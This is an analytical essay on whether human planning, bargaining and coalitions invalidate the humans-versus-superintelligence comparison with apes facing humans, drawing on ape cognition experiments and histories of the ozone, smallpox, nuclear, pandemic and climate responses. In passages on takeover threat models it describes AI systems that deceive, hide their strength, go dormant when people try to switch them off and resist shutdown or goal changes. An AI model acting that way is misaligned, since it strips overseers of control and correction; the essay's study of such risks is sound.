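# Whether human planning, bargaining and coordination break the comparison between humans facing superintelligent AI and apes facing humans

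## The comparison with apes and the objection to it

The second species argument compares humans facing advanced AI to great apes facing humans. Gorillas and chimpanzees survive where people leave them room to, and people have this power over them because of superior abilities, chiefly mental ones. On this argument, an AI with abilities superior to those of humans would have the same power over humans. The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and persuasion. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* uses the word more loosely, for any AI that surpasses human intellect "in a broad array of areas", which could include an AI that negotiates poorly. The stricter sense matters more here because anyone who hopes to out-plan such an AI, or to rally people against it,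 is competing with it at strategy and persuasion.

The worry is mostly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers and other humans do not share. Such an AI could harm people without hating them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of people bulldozing ant colonies to build suburbs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared training to evolution to explain how an AI could end up with goals that nobody chose. Evolution gave humans a taste for fatty foods, which served them well until they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small mismatch between what humans pursued and what had kept them alive grew large as their technology improved.

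### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the argument that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Its premises are that humans dominate mainly because they are better at thinking and coordinating, that a new "species" with superior abilities would come to dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species. The best-known version comes from the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that the gorilla's ancestors accidentally started the line that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy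 alongside machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

The first premise of the four-step version includes "coordination". A longer treatment by the same group, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, mentions only cognitive abilities. Its page lists the objection that human dominance may owe less to clever individuals than to the human ability to communicate and to store knowledge in culture and artifacts. Pointing out that humans rule through organisation doesn't rebut the four-step version, because its first premise already grants this. The dispute is then over whether an AI would surpass humans at organising too.

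The comparison has other weak spots. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where he writes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He also notes that a lone human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

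These cases suggest that extra intelligence does not bring dominance at every point on the scale, and that something particular happened with humans. Humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to plan together and pass on what they learned, in which case a superintelligence would be past the same threshold and apes would not. Or the change may have been one part of a long, gradual increase, in which case a superintelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is right, and comparisons with animals can't settle it because no animal is above humans on the scale. Carlsmith still takes the risk seriously despite the gaps in the argument. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent.

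### The organisation objection

One remark about gorillas points straight at the objection. It appears in Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals*, a sixty-second read that Big Think published without a speaker's name. Gorillas, the unnamed speaker observes, could save their species only if they were to "conspire and gang up against humans", and "They are not able to do that." The speaker goes on to a gloomy conclusion about AI. But humans *are* able to do that. They conspire and gang up all the time, and they write down the terms. Put as an argument, which may be called the organisation objection, the thought runs:

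1. Apes are helpless before humans because they lack foresight, bargaining, coalitions, law and tools that improve from one generation to the next.
2. Humans have all five.
3. So humans would not be helpless before a superintelligent AI in the same way.

Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, comes close to this. He reports that most experts think humans can avoid demotion "to the status of gorillas" only by keeping control of the technology through suitable rules and an approach that involves many stakeholders. He adds that AI's future is in human hands because even the most advanced AI will be a product of human ingenuity.

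The second premise is easy to defend. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) distinguishes individual intelligence from collective intelligence, which lets a group achieve by cooperating what no member could achieve alone, and finds no species that has taken this further than humans. Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019) attributes human power over the environment to a "socially scalable intelligence". Transpolitica gives the example of people holding off gorillas, elephants and tigers, all of them stronger, by using spears and tranquiliser guns, grouping together and outwitting them.

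The first premise is the riskier one, partly because apes may not lack all five capacities entirely, and partly because it is a claim about causes. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (Brock, 2026) objects that the gorilla comparison presents a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would produce the same relationship between humans and a machine. The organisation objection tries to fill that gap by naming five capacities and attributing the apes' helplessness to their absence. Brock instead asks anyone who uses the comparison to identify what the machine can accomplish and explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. That demand seems fair, but it seems equally fair to ask defenders of the objection to go beyond listing human talents and explain how each of the five would protect people from this particular kind of opponent.

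Suppose both premises are true. What follows is that humans are less helpless than apes. Many people who make the objection want something stronger, namely that humans would be able to keep control, and that does not follow. Apes may be helpless for want of these capacities, but a creature that has them could be helpless for some other reason. Chimpanzees plan better than mice do, and neither decides what happens to the forest. To get from "less helpless" to "in control" takes a further premise:

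4. The five capacities, as humans actually use them, are enough to stop a superintelligent AI or to hold it to terms they can live with.

The serious disagreement is over premise 4, which concerns how humans use their capacities as well as whether they have them, and compares those capacities with an opponent's. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said chimpanzees never switched humanity off because humans "can anticipate threats and plan around them", and that a superintelligent agent could do the same, much better. Carlsmith extends the point from planning to organisation. The most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, but artificial agents can also form groups and invent tools. An organisation staffed by AI would not be limited by human ability, as companies are, or guided by human values, as companies mostly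 are.

### Two conditions in the reply

The usual reply to the objection is that none of the five capacities would work against a superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that reduces speakers' claims about AI risk to chains of cause and effect, summarizes this reply as "Humans cannot control, negotiate with, or contest a far more capable AI." The study counts six chains of this kind from four speakers. In all six, the gap in intelligence lets the smarter party model, predict and exploit the other. A larger group, fourteen chains from twelve speakers, depends on the AI's goals. In these, most possible sets of goals have no place for humans, so a capable AI with such goals displaces them.

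The reply depends on two separate conditions, that the other party is much smarter than humans and that it gains nothing from a deal with them. Whether it gains depends largely on leverage, which is what one side can withhold from the other or the harm it can inflict. A union has some leverage over an employer, but apes have almost none over people.

A much smarter AI might still gain from a deal with humans if it depended on their work. For example, an AI might run in data centres that human crews power, cool and repair, and have no machines to replace them. However well it could negotiate, it could shut down if the crews stopped working. On the podcast Manifold, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, described the future he fears, in which AI "no longer needs humans" because it can build its own infrastructure and make its own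 improvements, and might find people too slow to be useful. Reaching that point depends on factories and supply chains as well as intelligence, so an AI could be far more intelligent than people for some time and still need them.

A party can also have nothing to gain from a deal even if it is no smarter than the other side. An army that wants a valley empty has no use for the inhabitants' labour or taxes, even if its generals are no cleverer than they are. The inhabitants can't buy the army off, but they may be able to beat it. Nuclear contamination is the extreme case. Nobody can bargain with it, but people do contain it, with difficulty, because, as Carlsmith points out, it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would be.

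Some writers tie the conditions together. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent a superintelligence may be to humans, and offers as evidence how people treat anthills and pigs. The anthill fits this claim, but the pig doesn't quite fit because, as the paper itself observes, people farm pigs for bacon. People want what pigs supply, but they don't need to bargain for it because pigs can't withhold it. So a party may gain nothing from a deal either because it wants nothing the other side has or because it can simply take what it wants. More intelligence probably does make taking easier, and to that extent the conditions are connected. But the connection depends on the power to take, so people who control something that an AI cannot seize or replace would still have leverage over it, however wide the gap.

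Published accounts of the danger tend to leave out whether the AI still depends on humans. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the disastrous situation as one where a system is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, pursues a goal that conflicts with what almost everyone prefers, and resists being shut down or having its goal changed. It calls a human victory over a system far smarter than any person highly doubtful. All of this could be true of an AI that still depended on humans for its electricity.

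The two conditions threaten different human capacities. If AI is far more intelligent than humans, it might anticipate their plans, coalitions, laws and defensive tools, or turn these against them. It could also undermine bargaining if it can deceive. If AI has nothing to gain from a deal, this mainly weakens bargaining, and people can still plan and build defences. Humans therefore keep some of the means that apes lack if only one condition holds, so the reply is strongest when both do.

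### When humans could use these capacities

Timing matters as much as the opponent does. Humans could plan, bargain and organise at three stages:

- before anyone builds a superintelligent AI;
- while such an AI exists but is still weaker than humanity;
- after it has become stronger than humanity.

The comparison with apes is weakest before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Neither condition of the reply applies at that stage, because there is no other party yet, and a worried human has only other humans to persuade or outmanoeuvre. Carlsmith writes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer on purpose the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of the process that produces an AI. He regards this as a more important gap in the analogy than the mice, though he adds that whether the control will be good enough is a further question. Russell's own proposals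 also belong at this stage. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he said that chimpanzees cannot work out how humans might make them extinct, since they cannot begin to comprehend nuclear weapons. In the same interview he asked for "a barrier across the track", meaning that a developer would have to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before releasing a system, as aircraft makers do. Gorillas could not have asked for such a rule, and Russell evidently thinks humans can foresee the danger well enough to justify one even if they fail to foresee its details.

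One school of thought holds that nearly everything depends on this stage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes its view that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI goals that people share) is irreversible, because nobody could afterwards regain control or change the AI's goals. If that is right, humans do have an advantage over apes, but they lose it once such a superintelligence is activated. They may also fail to use the advantage while they have it. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman relates a conversation in which Russell discussed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Both had said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop, but nobody had agreed.

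While the AI exists but is weaker, it should be compared with humanity acting together. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) considers a single AI that combines all existing machine abilities and says it would on average outperform any one person across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Coalitions and law could decide the outcome against such an AI. Governments can already act on systems well short of superintelligence. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because it had shown cyberattack abilities in testing, and that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

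But people may not know when this stage is ending. *Human ≠ AGI* warns that an AI can be dangerous without being general, since superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. A system could therefore pass the point where humans can stop it while it still looks weak on most tests. It could also have reasons to hide its strength. Transpolitica describes an AI that goes dormant when people try to switch it off and later resumes its activity. It also notes that an AI heading for disaster may look to observers like it is working brilliantly.

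Once an AI is stronger than humans, foresight alone does little to protect them. Transpolitica argues that people might realise something is going catastrophically wrong, but that this would not hinder the outcome. Human safety then depends on earlier defences that still work, on the AI still wanting something from people, or on its goodwill. One objection to the second species argument, listed by AI Impacts, is that more powerful countries today influence weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually regained independence. This shows that a large difference in power need not end in extinction. But the colonising powers were human societies with no great advantage in intelligence, and they usually wanted labour, taxes or trade from the people they ruled. Their history is therefore weak evidence about an AI that is far more intelligent than people and wants nothing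 from them.

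## What apes can and cannot do about a threat from humans

According to the organisation objection, apes are helpless against humans because they lack five capacities: law, foresight, bargaining, coalitions and tools. Apes do lack law, but the evidence from experiments and field observations on the other four is mixed.

### Saving tools and stockpiling stones

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested whether bonobos and orangutans would prepare for a future need. The apes first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. Each ape then entered a room where a clear panel blocked the container and the pipe lay among three useless objects. The ape could carry something to a waiting room. An hour later, the researchers removed the panel and any leftover tools and let the ape back in. It could get the grapes only if it had taken the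 pipe and brought it back.

Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that six apes each tried this 16 times and succeeded 7 times on average, with individual scores ranging from 2 to 15. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* gives a lower success rate, about 30 percent. An ape choosing at random would pick the pipe one time in four, and it would still have to bring the pipe back. The two best apes then had to wait 14 hours overnight. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that Kuno, a bonobo, succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, and Live Science reports that Dokana, an orangutan, succeeded in 7 of 11.

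The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubts that this is planning. He told Science News that the apes had practised with the pipe and never with the other objects, so they might have linked the pipe with getting grapes. Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule this out by offering other apes a reward just for bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus in sight, and most of those apes did not bring it.

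Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, thinks the doubt remains. He simulated the experiment with a model that learns only by association. The model stores a value for each action. After each action, it moves that action's value towards the inborn value of whatever comes next plus the value that thing has gained through experience. The apparatus gains value because grapes follow it, and taking the pipe then gains value because it leads to the apparatus. The simulated ape comes to prefer the pipe without picturing the next morning. The simulation matched the main patterns in the experiment's results, so association could explain them, though Lind does not show that it does.

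The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because an animal that learns only by association can repeat preparations that were rewarded before, but it can't prepare for a disaster that happens only once, such as extinction.

Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, is a harder case for the sceptics. *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee* (Osvath, 2009) describes his behaviour, which began in 1997 when he started throwing stones at visitors. According to *Chimpanzee collects ammo for “premeditated” tourist-stoning* (Yong, 2009), staff searched his island and found five caches along the shore facing the public, each holding three to eight missiles. A caretaker then watched him from hiding for five days. Santino gathered the stones calmly in the morning before the zoo opened and threw them hours later, when he was agitated. By the next year he was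 also breaking pieces off the island's concrete to throw.

The case rests on one animal, and nobody recorded in detail how he came to make the first caches, so the follow-up is more useful. In *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, Osvath and Karvonen (2012) watched him in 2010, when a guide moved visitors back each time he made a threatening display. After several such retreats, he carried a heap of hay out from his indoor enclosure, placed it near the visitors' area while they were away and put projectiles under it. Over the season, observers recovered 46 projectiles, 35 of them from under hay or behind logs and rock. He displayed before 7 of his 8 throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, and before none of his 8 throws from hiding places. Osvath and Karvonen argue that he was setting up an event he had never experienced. They grant that he could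 have done so by understanding where people can see, without any idea of what people think.

The stones did Santino little good. By 2009 zoo workers had seen him throw them on about 50 occasions in a decade, and he had hit a handful of people and injured none, according to Scientific American's *Planning of the Apes*. Staff cleared away hundreds of caches, and the zoo castrated him in the hope of making him less aggressive. In December 2022 staff shot and killed four chimpanzees after an escape. Santino was among the first three whose deaths the zoo announced, according to Live Science's *Three chimps shot dead and four remain on the loose*. The reason the zoo gave was the danger of loose chimpanzees, not his stone throwing. Santino could anticipate a crowd later in the day, but nothing suggests that he could anticipate a decision by the zoo's management or do anything about one.

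### Bargaining and working together

Chimpanzees can also settle a conflict over food. *Simian Oeconomicus II* summarizes a negotiation game by Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello in which two chimpanzees had to work together on one of two tasks. One task paid both equally, for example five pieces of food each, and the other paid ten pieces to one animal and one to the other. If they didn't agree on a task, neither got anything. Pairs cooperated in 78 to 94 percent of trials across the experiments. The dominant animal preferred the unequal task, yet subordinates got the equal one in 22 to 56 percent of trials, because the dominant animal needed a partner and even a weak chimpanzee could refuse to help.

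The chimpanzees did not talk it over in any form. Partners sometimes waited at different trays for up to three minutes, but the researchers never saw a clear signal pass between them. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes how one chimpanzee quite often went to the doorway between the rooms and stared at the other, but neither tried to coax its partner over.

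Whether chimpanzees care about fair terms is unsettled. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Max Planck Society's *Fair play in chimpanzees* (2007) reports that chimpanzees neither made fair offers nor rejected unfair ones in a version run by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Tomasello. *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, by Proctor, Williamson, Sarah Brosnan and colleagues, used tokens instead. One chimpanzee chose between a token that rewarded both animals equally and one that favoured itself, and it needed its partner's cooperation to exchange the token for food. These chimpanzees did split the rewards. The contrast suggests that the design of the task matters a lot, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

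Apes seem to find it harder to plan for a later trade with humans. Osvath and Karvonen cite a study in which chimpanzees failed to learn to bring an item that they could later exchange with a person for food, despite extensive training with the item. The same chimpanzees succeeded at a task with tools. Saving something for a machine may be easier than saving it for a trading partner, but one failed exchange task isn't enough to show that apes can't plan for a trade.

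Coalitions need communication as well as shared interests. Melis and Rossano (2022), in *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, review the experiments and find that apes can deliberately signal to a partner, but the partner often struggles to use the information. Wild chimpanzees use calls to recruit others to a hunt. In one experiment, however, an adult male needed a second animal to pull a handle at the same time as he did. When he tired of waiting for a two-year-old female, he caught her and brought her to the apparatus. In another experiment, an adult human stopped halfway through a joint task. Every child tried to get the adult to resume, but none of the three hand-raised chimpanzees did. Chimpanzees in other studies have taken a person's hand to ask for help, so it may matter how well the animal knows the person.

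### Snares and the recovery of the mountain gorilla

The most direct example of apes defending themselves against humans is gorillas dismantling snares in Rwanda. Poachers there catch antelope by bending a branch to the ground and tying a noose to it, and these snares sometimes kill young gorillas. In July 2012, a tracker from the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund was about to disarm a snare when two gorillas about four years old got to it first, and one broke the branch while the other freed the noose. They then destroyed a second snare that the tracker had not noticed.

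This was a field observation with no control condition, so it doesn't show how the gorillas learned to do it or whether they knew what a snare was for. Even on the most generous reading, they had found a defence against the snare but no way to stop the poacher from setting another the next day.

The survival of mountain gorillas has depended on people. In the early 1980s, about 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes, one of their two remaining habitats. A survey in 2015–16 found 604 there, and a 2018 survey found 459 in and around Bwindi, the other habitat, for a total of 1,063. During those decades, governments and conservation groups sent out patrols, removed snares and paid for vets, partly with money from tourists. The gorillas did not become better at planning or negotiating. They had something people wanted, but they could not use it to bargain.

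### What apes lack

Apes lack language that can describe distant events, and this matters more than some of the other capacities they lack. They can signal a little about the future. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013) found in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* that the direction in which a male Sumatran orangutan called near his night nest predicted his travel better than chance until late the next afternoon. Two chimpanzees trained on a keyboard of symbols learned to ask each other for tools. Neither ability would let one gorilla tell another about a poacher it saw last month or a road that people plan to build. Without language that can do this, apes can't make agreements with another species about what either side will do next year.

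Apes also don't cooperate with strangers on a large scale. Wild chimpanzees are usually hostile to neighbouring groups and sometimes kill their members. Bonobos are more tolerant, but no apes have joined forces across a whole forest. Melis and colleagues compared chimpanzees with children, and their results suggest that, even between two familiar partners, humans think strategically in ways that sustain long-term cooperation and chimpanzees do not.

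The difference between apes and humans is less clear-cut with tools. Science News describes Sumatran orangutans that use sticks to open a prickly fruit, while nearby groups open it by hand or avoid it, so a technique can spread within a group. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2026), a study of bonobos in a sanctuary, notes that bonobos rarely use tools in the wild but use many in captivity. Some gorillas can break a snare, but apes don't seem to improve the tools they inherit from one generation to the next.

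The objection's first premise is therefore too strong. Apes have some foresight, some ability to bargain and a rudimentary defence. A safer claim is that they lack the forms of these capacities that would let them learn what humans intend and organise against it. The experiments don't show that this lack fully explains why apes are helpless against humans. If gorillas could talk, they would still face people with rifles, though they might find it much easier to win those people's sympathy.

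### The threshold claim

Some writers think these gaps make the comparison with AI misleading. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences between chimpanzees and modern humans. A species can go from having no physics to having physics only once, and later gains, such as predicting the planets' motions a little more accurately, are small next to that first step. Similarly, humans already collect energy on a vast scale, so a successor could only collect more. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans are capable of it, so they could understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. On this view, an AI would baffle people less than politics baffles a chimpanzee. Vinding adds that this doesn't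 justify complacency about AI.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong essay self-described as "underinformed musings", points out that lions and leopards fairly often kill chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees are smarter. It suggests that humans dominate because they differ qualitatively from all other animals, but leaves open whether AI would differ from humans in a similar way. One commenter argues that it would not, because a creature either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so an AI could differ from humans only in speed.

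Speed might be enough, however. Vinding himself says that both leaps happened mostly between early humans and today's humans, through thousands of years of culture, and that early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn. Another comment under the essay quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. If both are right, apes ended up at people's mercy because of the knowledge and technology that people built up later, not because of human minds alone. An AI might build these up much faster than people can.

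More basically, crossing the threshold for planning and negotiation does not by itself protect one side from another that is better at both. Both sides in a lawsuit can read the law, for example, and one still loses. How contests between unequal players turn out is a separate question. A small scientific advance can also have large effects. A laboratory could design a dangerous virus without making a discovery as large as evolution by natural selection.

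An AI also doesn't have to repeat the step from being unable to pass on knowledge to being able to, because developers train language models on human writing, which gives the models human language and much of human culture from the start. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* point out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI might copy itself in minutes and hold expert knowledge of every field at once. The essay's writer replies that it isn't obvious how much being better at passing on knowledge matters, compared with being able to do it at all. That doubt is fair, and the ape studies don't resolve it, because apes haven't taken that first step. Another commenter observes that the same methods might have achieved little in 1950, without the internet to learn from. An AI trained this way would owe its abilities to people, but this gives them little leverage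 over it, because they can't withhold what it has already learned.

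## How well humanity has acted on foreseen catastrophes

Humans can prepare for disasters that have never happened. Chemists warned that industrial gases would damage the ozone layer before anyone had measured the damage, and engineers have practised pushing an asteroid off course while no large one was heading for Earth. But people have also watched some dangers approach for decades and done little about them. The organisation objection depends on humans acting on what they foresee, so their record of acting is more relevant to it than their ability to predict.

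"Foresight" combines four steps, and each can fail separately: someone has to see the threat, people with the power to act have to believe it, they have to agree on a remedy, and someone has to carry it out, often for decades after the public has lost interest. For example, a town can believe a flood warning and approve a sea wall but never build it.

### Warnings that people acted on

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule without being used up, so it can destroy thousands more. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it can cause skin cancer. CFC makers disputed the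 theory for years, though the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Far more ozone had been lost than models had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a full phase-out by 1996, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so holding out brought little advantage. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

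The ozone layer has been recovering since about 2000. According to a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In September 2026 Celeste Saulo, the head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), said full recovery should take a few decades, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026). The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and WMO (2026) puts its greatest ozone loss at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, because the hole also depends on the weather. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average for the season, after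 a sharp fall in temperature high above the South Pole.

Smallpox required less foresight, since it was already killing about two million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967. Health workers first tried to vaccinate whole populations. Where that failed, they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This targeted approach worked because the virus infects only humans, causes an obvious rash and spreads fairly slowly. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Cold War rivals worked together on the campaign. The Soviet Union proposed it and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified effort.

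The year-2000 computer fault came from programmers' habit of storing only the last two digits of a year, so that many programs would treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer was warning about this by the 1970s, but most organisations began repairs only in the 1990s. By common estimates they spent several hundred billion dollars, and the date passed with mostly minor failures. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a program miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Sceptics point out that Italy and other countries that prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending may have been unnecessary. But those countries relied less on old systems and could use software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. The repairs probably prevented serious trouble, but nobody knows how much.

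Asteroid defence has worked in a test but hasn't yet been needed in an emergency. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 32 minutes, well beyond the 73-second change NASA had set as the minimum for success. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and by 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1 percent. Further observations brought this close to zero within about a week. If they hadn't, space agencies would have had nearly eight years to respond. But the search for asteroids is behind schedule. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half.

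### Warnings that led to too little

In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, a committee of scientists under James Franck told the US government that it could not keep a monopoly on the bomb for long and that an arms race would follow. A year later the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. In either order, one side would be exposed while it waited for the other to do its part. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent. The Soviet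 Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Governments later agreed on a more modest measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members renounced such weapons and accepted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, since American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

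The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

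Before 2020, experts repeatedly warned of a pandemic. International health rules from 2005 required countries to develop the ability to detect and report outbreaks. British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, as American officials did in 2019, and both exercises exposed serious weaknesses. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normal. Earlier research helped laboratories produce vaccines within a year, even where official planning had failed.

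In May 2025 WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement but put off the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted to let users obtain the sequences anonymously, which would leave poorer countries handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Negotiators missed the original target of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May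 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds were planned before then. Nobody in these talks appears to doubt that another pandemic will come, but countries still disagree about who should give what to whom.

Climate change has had the longest run of warnings. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US government that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, which is close to current estimates. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, and in Paris in 2015 they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by a significant amount.

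Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. To keep the temperature overshoot as small as is still possible, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent from that level by 2035. Keeping all their pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap between pledged and required emissions in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, even counting pledges that depend on outside help. Against the stricter pathway in UNEP's previous edition, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The new figure is smaller because the new target is easier and lets temperatures peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before they fall.

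Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully meeting countries' climate pledges would lead to 2.6°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A year earlier, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave a lower range of 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 edition, attributes the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

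Agreement has become harder too. The COP31 climate summit in Antalya ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting its main political decision, for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. According to Hindustan Times' *No deal*, the central dispute was over fossil fuels, with more than 130 countries wanting the text to restate the move away from them and Saudi Arabia and Russia resisting stronger language. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that delegates were also divided over climate science, so even the second step, belief, is incomplete.

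The scores below are rough judgements, and they look much tidier than the history was.

| Case | Saw it | Believed it | Agreed on a remedy | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Yes, 1974 | Slowly | Yes, 1987 | Yes |
| Smallpox | Yes, already present | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1977 |
| Year-2000 fault | Yes, by the 1970s | Late | Little agreement needed | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
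| Nuclear arms race (Baruch Plan) | Yes, 1945 | Yes | No | No |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly, 1968 | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1972 | Not by the Soviet Union |
| Pandemics before 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly, 2005 | Poorly |
| Pandemics since 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet |
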